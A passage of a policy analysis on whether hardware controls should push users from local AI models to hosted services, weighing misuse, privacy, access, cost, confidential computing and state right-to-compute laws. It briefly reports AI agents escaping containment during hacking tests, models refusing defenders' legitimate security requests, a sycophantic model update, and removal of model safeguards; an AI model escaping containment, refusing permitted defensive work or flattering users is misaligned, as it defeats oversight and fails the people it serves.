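| 1% malicious; a tenth of both groups move | 9,900 | 100 | 50 | 10 |

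The results depend heavily on how rare misuse is. If one local user in a thousand is malicious, the developer wrongly flags ten people for each one it catches. The results also depend on whether malicious users move to hosted services at the same rate as everyone else. Some of them chose a local model to avoid being watched, so a tenth may be too high an estimate of the share who would move.

Counting users also overstates the gain if the malicious users who move are the least skilled. They might be 10 percent of malicious users but account for only 2 percent of the harm. And if they move to rented compute or a lightly monitored host, the number caught falls toward zero.

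The small Brazilian firm that gives up on its own server is one of the 49,500. Monitoring the firm through a hosted service would reveal its ordinary business, which it has an interest in keeping private, and almost certainly nothing about crime.

### Whether raising the cost still helps

Supporters of controls can reply that they don't need to catch everyone, because most crime is opportunistic and people give up when it becomes expensive or awkward. If 300 of the malicious users in the example above stopped instead of moving to the hosted service or staying on local machines, unmonitored misuse would fall by 40 percent. Most of that drop would come from the users who stopped, since only a tenth of the malicious users would be on the monitored service.

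This reply has become stronger as models have improved. The activist who broke into 14 organizations worked alone, and Anthropic says the campaigns it found would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. When one person with modest skills can do that much, discouraging such people matters more.

It is less clear that a hardware control would discourage malicious users. AISI estimated that a long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at list prices, compared with about $85 for a Claude Opus model. Somebody who can't afford a $6,599 graphics card can pay a host a few dollars instead. Some lawful users would also give up. If a tenth of them did, 9,900 lawful users would lose a tool in order to deny it to 300 malicious ones.

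Cheaper measures, such as enforcing rules on download sites, may work better. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that mass distribution of versions with the safeguards already removed is a separate problem. A download site that enforced its own rules would inconvenience casual misusers and few others, but it would have to act quickly because copies spread.

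### The risks of relying on a few providers

If most people used a few closed services, a decision by one company or government would affect all of them at once. In June 2026 the Trump administration declared Anthropic's most advanced models a security risk and barred everyone outside the United States from using them. The company then halted access, Good Morning America reported in *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026). A Brazilian firm that had replaced its own server with those models would have lost them through no fault of its own.

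Safeguards also stop some defenders. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a 2026 letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that closed models failed Hugging Face during its defense against an accidental cyberattack from OpenAI, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. The letter adds that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol later refused security requests from its author's team in a similar way. Verification programs should reduce this problem, but a company under attack may not have time to apply for one. If limits that kept GLM-5.2 from criminals had also kept it from Hugging Face, the company would have had a worse defense.

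Concentrating AI use in a few hosted services also makes their providers more attractive targets. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. It didn't reach the model, but it had already stolen production keys from one AI vendor. Each stolen key lets a criminal use computing power for free under someone else's identity, and the keys become more valuable as more AI use passes through these services.

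AI developers can also be a source of danger. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their agents had escaped containment during tests of hacking ability, according to CNAS. Moving people onto these companies' services would make users easier to monitor, but it would not help outsiders see what the companies' own models were doing.

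## Assessing the effect on privacy, access and independence

Most people a control pushed off their own machines would be lawful users. They would usually get a better model for less money, but they would depend on a company, and on the courts and governments with power over it, to keep their text private and the service running. Large customers can negotiate protection against some of these risks, but individuals and small firms mostly have to accept standard terms.

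### Privacy

Someone who asks a local model about a medical problem leaves a record only on their own computer. If they ask a hosted service, the company receives the question, and a lawsuit unrelated to the user can determine how long the company keeps the question.

The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023, alleging that the company had trained its models on the newspaper's articles without paying. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep all its chat logs so that the newspaper could look for evidence. The order covered chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erases within 30 days. When OpenAI asked the court to reconsider, the court said it was too early to judge whether the order was proportionate, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

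According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and ordinary API customers. It exempted the Enterprise and Edu plans, and businesses with a zero-retention contract, under which OpenAI never stores their prompts or answers. The exemptions therefore protected a university on an Edu plan but not a freelancer on a Plus plan.

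The duty to save new chats ended on September 26, 2025. OpenAI still holds logs from April to September of that year, and Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reports that it must also keep data from accounts the newspaper has flagged. In a separate ruling that November, the same judge ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million older chats, with identifying details removed, from users who were not parties to the case. A district judge upheld this order in January 2026.

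Local users are not fully protected either. A court can order them to preserve files, and police can seize a laptop. But they would normally know about it and could object, whereas ChatGPT users had to rely on OpenAI's lawyers to object for them.

### Continued access

The US directive that halted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026 targeted foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that it had to disable both models for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. Its other models remained available. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on July 1, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

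Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to evaluate whether they need controls that establish their users' nationality. With such controls, a company could comply with the next order by cutting off only foreign users. That would help a home user in Ohio but not a firm in São Paulo.

Developers also withdraw models for ordinary business reasons. OpenAI meant to drop GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but kept it for paying users after they protested. In January 2026, it announced the final retirement, and Fortune (2026) reports that users protested again. During a live podcast with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the hosts said they were receiving thousands of messages about GPT-4o. The dates below come from that announcement (OpenAI, 2026) and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

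| Model withdrawn | Notice | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | None | Back within days, for paying users |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | 15 days | Gone from ChatGPT; still in the API at the time |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | None | Fable 5 back after 19 days |
| GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT, June 2026 | 30 days | Gone from ChatGPT; still in the API at the time |
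| o3 in ChatGPT, August 2026 | 90 days | Gone from ChatGPT; still in the API at the time |

A developer cannot withdraw a model that someone has already downloaded. Osman claims that an iPhone can now run a model as good as GPT-4o, but that does not help people who were attached to GPT-4o itself, because OpenAI never published its weights.

Outages and account closures are more routine. On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, made ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many users for several hours. Anthropic reinstated 42,000 banned accounts on appeal in the first half of 2026, and most of their owners had presumably not deserved a ban.

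A hosted service is probably more reliable day to day, because home machines fail too, and replacing a graphics card at current prices is much harder than waiting out an outage. A local model protects better against a lasting loss of access, which is rarer but harder to plan for.

### Freedom to modify the model

A customer of a closed model gives up the freedom to retrain it on their own documents, remove its refusals or keep the same version for years. Some closed developers sell limited retraining, but the customer cannot take the retrained model elsewhere.

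Users notice this most with safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that many users find Fable's safeguards too broad, and those users can only complain or switch. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 during a cyberattack for this reason. Osman looks forward to a model as good as Fable that "will not refuse a request from you", but people who study misuse worry about such a model.

Most people never retrain a model, so they would lose little if they could not do so locally. A firm that does retrain models could rent compute and keep nearly all its freedom to adapt them. Some third-party hosts will also run a customer's own adapted version.

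### Cost

Light users save money on a hosted service, and many pay nothing. The risk is that prices rise once they depend on it, as Osman predicts. The earlier payback formula shows how far prices would have to rise before a new card was worth buying. For a small office that uses 10 million tokens a month and wants to recover the cost of a $6,599 RTX 5090 in two years:

*$6,599 ÷ 240 million tokens + $0.22 of electricity per million ≈ $28 per million tokens*

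That is about four times GPT-5's 2025 cost of $7.08 under Pan and colleagues' mix of two output tokens per input token, and about eight times its cost with three input tokens per output token. At 100 million tokens a month, the figure is about $3, roughly four times the illustrative price of a cheap hosted model. A small office is therefore better off using the hosted service now and buying a card only if prices jump.

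This plan works only if the office can still buy the card later. If a control blocked that purchase, the office would pay nothing extra today, but it would lose its fallback, and the host would have less reason to keep prices down.

### Quality

A user who moves to a hosted service mainly gains better models. The best model that fits on a gaming card is ten to twelve months behind the leading closed models, and a hosted service can also run models too large for any home machine.

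However, the quality of a hosted model can change without the customer's consent. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively, then withdrew it within days. That September, Anthropic disclosed that three technical faults had intermittently degraded Claude's answers over several weeks. A downloaded model never improves, but it stays the same, which matters to a researcher repeating an experiment or a firm that has tested a model for one task.

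### Zero-retention contracts

The court order to preserve logs in the New York Times case didn't affect customers with zero-retention contracts, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to save. But customers have this protection only as long as the company is willing to offer such contracts.

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers for its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that it does this because some attacks, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works, become visible only across many requests. Staff can read a conversation only through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags it, and Anthropic logs each access.

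Customers objected to the policy. Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers reviewed the policy, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026).

In response, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* sets out a plan to move the logs to the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's software would scan them for signs of misuse and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff would investigate. Anthropic planned to make this widely available in the fall of 2026 and promised eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until it was ready.

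Sending warnings to the customer works well when a criminal has stolen a bank's access key, but badly when the customer is the attacker, so Anthropic has to be careful about whom it accepts. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as globally important. A small firm in Brazil may not qualify, and the system does not cover consumer plans.

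### Confidential computing

Confidential computing would let customers rely on hardware, rather than the cloud company's promise, to keep their data private. The processor keeps data encrypted in memory, so the cloud company's staff and other software cannot read it. Before sending anything, the customer requests a signed report from the chip of the software it is running and checks the signature against the chipmaker's records. If the report is right, the customer sends data that only that program can decrypt.

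Confidential computing is vulnerable to physical attacks, and the host always has access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000 to read traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted the keys that sign the reports, which let them fake the checks for Nvidia's AI chips as well. Confidential computing therefore protects well against a curious employee or a court order for the host's records, but less well against a host determined to cheat.

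Compute rules may conflict with confidential computing. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, argued that the AI Diffusion Rule made it "effectively illegal". Cloud companies would have had to track what clusters of more than 10,000 chips were doing, to make sure that nobody was training a frontier model on them for China, and they could not do that if confidential computing hid the work from them.

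BIS never enforced that rule, but the argument partly applies to its replacement. The November 2026 rule depends mostly on where a customer is headquartered, which a provider can determine without reading any data. The exemption for recommender systems is harder to reconcile with sealed machines, because a data center that rents them to a large Chinese retailer would have to rely on the retailer's own account of what they run.

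The conflict arises only above 12 million TPP, so it does not affect individuals or small firms. It would affect them if a later rule required providers to report on ordinary customers' work. The hardware might resolve the conflict, since a signed report could in principle show a provider what type of program is running without revealing the data.

### Competing hosts and public computing

If several companies host the same open-weight model, a customer can switch to another host within minutes when one refuses service, overcharges or fails. Fable 5 customers could not do this in June, because the model had only one developer and every way of accessing it closed.

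Competition among hosts protects users only partly. One government can give the same order to every host in its territory, and competing hosts may rent from the same cloud company. Quality also varies between hosts. Moonshot began testing other companies' versions of its Kimi K2 in 2025 and found that some were much worse than its own at using software tools. Competition does little for privacy, because every host has to process the customer's text.

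Governments can also provide computing themselves. India subsidizes AI chip rental, the United States runs a pilot program that gives researchers access to computing, and Brazil's 2024 AI plan includes a national supercomputer. These programs mainly serve researchers and start-ups that apply for time. They also make the state the host, which may not help people who want privacy from the government. A Brazilian public center would still depend on Washington because, like the small firm, it would need an American license for its chips.

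### Laws that protect a right to compute

Some American states have tried to protect private computing by law. Montana's governor signed the first such statute on April 16, 2025. Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires any government restriction on privately owning or lawfully using "computational resources" to be necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. The definition of that term is broad enough to cover graphics cards, downloaded models and hosted services.

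If a Montana city required a permit for powerful home servers, an owner could challenge it, and the city would have to show that nothing less restrictive would work. Under the law, compelling interests include stopping fraud and harmful deepfakes and dealing with nuisances from data centers.

The act would not block the November 2026 rule, the Chip Security Act or a federal training license, because it binds only state and local government and the Constitution puts federal law above state law. It does not bind companies either, so OpenAI can still refuse a customer and Micro Center can still ask for a no-export pledge. A later Montana legislature could repeal it, which may be why New Hampshire lawmakers first tried a constitutional amendment.

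No other state appears to have followed Montana so far. The table draws on Barkley and Chinault's *Right to Compute Explained* and on *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI*, a count by the Local Solutions Support Center (LSSC), which opposes state limits on local lawmaking. The outcome of New Hampshire's second bill comes from Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

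| Measure | Latest reported status |
|---|---|
| Montana SB 212 | In force since April 2025 |
| New Hampshire CACR 6, a constitutional amendment | Rejected by the House |
| New Hampshire HB 1124 | Sent for further study in 2026; did not become law |
| Ohio HB 392 | Introduced; not advancing in late April 2026 |
| South Carolina H 4657 | Introduced; not advancing in late April 2026 |
| Virginia HB 1521 | Introduced; not advancing in late April 2026 |

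ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* notes that the bill would still have allowed laws against scams and harmful deepfakes. ALEC Action is the lobbying arm of the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group whose model bill is the basis for most of these proposals. Idaho lawmakers took another approach in 2025 with a bill to prohibit AI-specific regulation, according to Center for Data Innovation's *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* (2025).

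Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, an advocacy group, warn that limits on computing could force people "to rely exclusively on centralized cloud providers". They imagine a family whose home server the state considers too powerful to run without approval. The closest real example they give is California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and they concede that its thresholds were meant only for the largest developers.

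Critics suggest that right-to-compute bills would benefit large companies. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* notes that the bills appeared just as some of the world's largest companies were racing to build data centers. LSSC objects that most of the bills would set a very high legal bar for any local restriction on AI.

Both sides have reasonable arguments, but state laws have little effect on whether people use local or hosted AI. The measures that could move people off their own machines are federal, foreign or commercial, and a state statute cannot stop them.

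### The argument that hosted services widen access

Most people in the world could never afford a gaming card that costs thousands of dollars. A hosted service needs only a phone and an internet connection, and often has a free version. Anthropic wrote in June that Fable 5 was "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", very few of whom could have run anything comparable at home.

Shared chips also serve more people than home graphics cards do, so if chips are scarce, a rule that steers them toward data centers could let more people use AI.

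This is a good argument for hosted services but a weaker one for controls on owning hardware. A student with only a phone gains almost nothing when a neighbor cannot buy a graphics card, unless enough chips move to data centers to lower hosted prices. Some users, such as companies headquartered in China, also face limits on hosted access. People on free plans get the least protection. For example, the New York Times order covered their chats but not those of Enterprise customers.

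### What the three users stand to lose

| | US home user with a gaming PC | Small Brazilian firm | Company headquartered in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Would lose the most, with only consumer terms as protection | Would expose client data to a foreign host and its courts | Would exchange its own servers for a Chinese host within Beijing's reach |
| Continued access | Good: many services, and a local model to fall back on | Open to American orders against foreigners | American closed models already refuse it |
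| Modifying the model | Would lose it unless they rent chips | Could keep it by renting chips | Could keep it only while a provider will rent to it |
| Cost | Already owns the card | Would save money at most levels of use | Would depend on Chinese hosts' capacity |
| Quality | Would gain 10 to 12 months | Would gain about as much, or more on hard tasks | Would gain less, since it can use only Chinese or open-weight models |

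Home users in the US would lose the most privacy by moving to hosted services, but they have the least reason to move. Many will use a hosted model for hard questions and a local one for private matters.

The Brazilian firm has the hardest choice. Cost, quality and the license requirement all favor a hosted service. It should still prefer an open-weight model that several companies host, ideally in more than one country, and keep a smaller version on a machine that needs no license. If it handles medical or legal records, the weaker local model may be the better choice from the start.

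Independence from American suppliers matters more to the Chinese company than quality, because those suppliers have already shut it out. Its own servers also give it some privacy from other Chinese companies, though probably little from the Chinese state. It has the strongest reason of the three to own its hardware, but American rules make that hardest for it.
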